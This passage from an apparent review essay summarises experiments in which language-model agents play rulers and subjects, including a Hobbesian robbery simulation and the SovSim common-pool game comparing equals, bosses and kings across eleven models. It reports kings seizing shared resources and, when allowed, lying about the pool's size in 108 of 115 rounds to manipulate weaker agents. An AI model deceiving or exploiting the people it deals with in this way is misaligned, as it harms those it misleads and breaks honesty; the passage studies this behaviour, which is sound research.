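Dai and colleagues compare this to Hobbes's account of how people escape the state of nature by submitting to a sovereign. It also resembles life under Olson's stationary bandit. But once at peace, the agents mostly farmed their own land. They accepted about a third of trade offers before there was a ruler and slightly less than a third afterwards, so trade grew only because they made more offers.

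The rules and instructions explain much of the result. Farming 10 units of land produced 5 units of food a day on average, five times what an agent ate, so hunger seldom forced anyone to rob at the start. Each agent was told that it was self-centred and free of ethical restraint, and that a successful robbery would raise its social position but farming would not. The rules barred subordinates from resisting their ruler, which alone would have made resistance rare once everyone had submitted.

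Technical settings had a large effect too. When Dai and colleagues limited the model to its more likely responses, agents only robbed and resisted. When the limits were very loose, some agents chose actions that did not exist, such as "party". Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to settle under a ruler, probably because they forgot their defeats and kept fighting. Changing the numbers for aggressiveness and greed in the instructions made little difference.

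The simulation shows that a language model can act out Hobbes's story when its instructions favor that outcome. The simulation is poor evidence of how models would treat weaker parties under other instructions, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

### Language models as kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) turns the experiment by Cox and colleagues into a repeated game for language models, called SovSim. Four agents share a pool of 120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to 30 a round, in multiples of 3, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 120. A full pool refills completely if the agents together take no more than 60. If less than 12 remains, the pool is gone for good. As in the original, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

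Borah ran four versions. In the first, all four agents are equals who choose at the same time. In the second, a boss chooses last but can take no more than 30. In the third, a king chooses last and can take everything left. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool before they choose. The table shows in how many of five runs the pool survived all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
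|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **GPT-5** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **o3** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **o4-mini** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mistral-Large-3** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Grok-4.1** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
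| **Total out of 55** | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Borah ran each version only five times, using a setting that makes a model give its likeliest answer each time. Some models therefore produced the same result in all five runs, so the sample provides even less information than its size suggests. But the difference between equals and kings is too large and too common across models to be an accident. It also persisted in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when Borah used more random settings, and when neutral labels replaced "king" and "peasant" in the instructions.

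The same model plays all four roles in every run, so the game tests how a model uses a stronger position, not how a more capable model treats a less capable one. Testing that would require putting different models in the same game, which might also make it harder for the agents to predict each other.

SovSim also differs from trade because the peasants have no output to offer the king. The pool, an asset in the terms used earlier, refills by itself, so the king does not need the peasants and would be better off without them. A king who spares the pool may be protecting its own future income, and the peasants benefit only because they share the pool.

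### Why the pools collapsed

Across the eleven models, Borah found that the larger the share of the remaining pool the dominant agent took, the fewer rounds the pool lasted (r = −0.86). Part of this correlation follows from the rules, since a king that takes nearly everything ends the game at once. In the ordinary king game, the Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B kings took the whole remainder in the first round of every run, and the GPT-4o-mini king took nearly all of it.

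GPT-5's kings took an average of 37.5% of what the peasants left, almost the same as the 37.3% its bosses took from the workers. Yet the pool lasted all 12 rounds under a boss and fewer than four on average under a king. The main difference was how the weaker agents behaved.

Under a boss, GPT-5's workers took about 9 each, which left room for the boss to take 30 without shrinking the pool. Cooperation held, but the boss earned about 26 in a typical round, compared with about 19 for each worker. Under a king, the peasants had no such limit on the ruler's take to plan around. They took more than a sustainable share in 64% of their moves, compared with 8% for the workers. One GPT-5 peasant reasoned that taking the full 30 was the safest choice because the king might empty the pool. The king had started the pool's decline by taking too much in the first round, but the peasants' fear that the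 king would take even more helped deplete it.

Peasants run by o3 and o4-mini often reasoned the same way. Borah points out that this is the right answer for a game with one round. It is wrong when more rounds follow and the king thinks ahead, even if he is completely selfish.

Suppose two rounds are left, the pool is full, and the peasants take 18 each, leaving 66. If the king takes all 66, it earns 22 and the game ends. If it takes 6 and leaves 60, it earns 2 from what it took and 15 as its share of the rest, and the pool refills. Even if each peasant then takes 30 in the last round, the king can take the final 30 and earn another 10, for a total of 27. With more rounds left, it would gain much more by not emptying the pool.

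A peasant can earn more by leaving enough to make saving worthwhile for the king. If the other two peasants take 30 each with two rounds left and the third takes only 6, the king does better by saving the remaining 54 than by taking it. The third peasant then earns 25.5 over the two rounds. If it also took 30, too little would remain to be worth saving, and it would earn only 10.

So most of these collapses were not profitable predation. In one run, a GPT-4o-mini king found 78 in the pool and took 72, which earned it 25.5. Taking 18 would have earned it 21 and left a full pool for the next round. It gave up eleven rounds of income for an extra 4.5. The model could do the arithmetic, since it scored 100% when Borah asked it separately to choose a sustainable amount, but its choice as king took only the current round into account.

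Llama-3.3-70B's peasants began by taking a sustainable 15 each, but the king took 60 and the pool shrank to 30. They then took 9 each, which seemed moderate but left only 3 in the pool.

GPT-4o kept the pool alive under a king in all five runs, mostly because its kings took modest amounts for eleven rounds and waited until the last to take about 75. One king explained that there was no longer any need to consider sustainability. The formula predicts this of a selfish party when future gains disappear, so the eleven rounds of restraint were no evidence that the king would spare the peasants once it had nothing to gain from doing so. Gemini-3.1-Flash's kings were more restrained and took more than a fair share in only one round out of twelve.

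Greater capability did not reliably bring more patience or trust. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did better under a king than GPT-5 and o3, which OpenAI released a year later. Much more capable models existed by late 2026, and they might do better or worse.

### Lies and limits

In the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, kings who could announce a false figure for the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which could persuade peasants to take less and leave more for the king. The instructions had said that the announcement did not need to be true, so the models would probably lie less often without that hint.

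For these six models, lying did not significantly shorten the life of the pool, which was already short under a king, but it raised the king's average share of the remainder from about 56% to 65%. Borah also had two people classify samples of the models' written reasoning. They judged about 90% of the GPT-4o king's samples to be concerned with the group when the king could not lie, and 50% when it could. Each figure comes from only about ten samples.

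Human kings in Cox and colleagues' experiment took about $48, which is $18.16 above the $30 limit on other players. Borah compares only the $18.16 with the 17.40 that GPT-4o took as king in the first round, and concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones. GPT-4o's kings took much less than the human kings did, and the closest model was Llama-3.3-70B, whose kings took 60. The comparison is loose, because the human kings were students who played only one round and so had no future income to protect.

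A limit on the strongest player helped both people and models. In the common-pool game with students, groups with a boss did about as well as groups of equals, and significantly better than groups with a king. In the six models for which Borah made the comparison, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. The limit restrained the boss directly, and in GPT-5's case it also gave the workers a reason to hold back, because they knew the most they could lose. But the software enforced the limit, so neither experiment tested whether a boss strong enough to break it would respect it.
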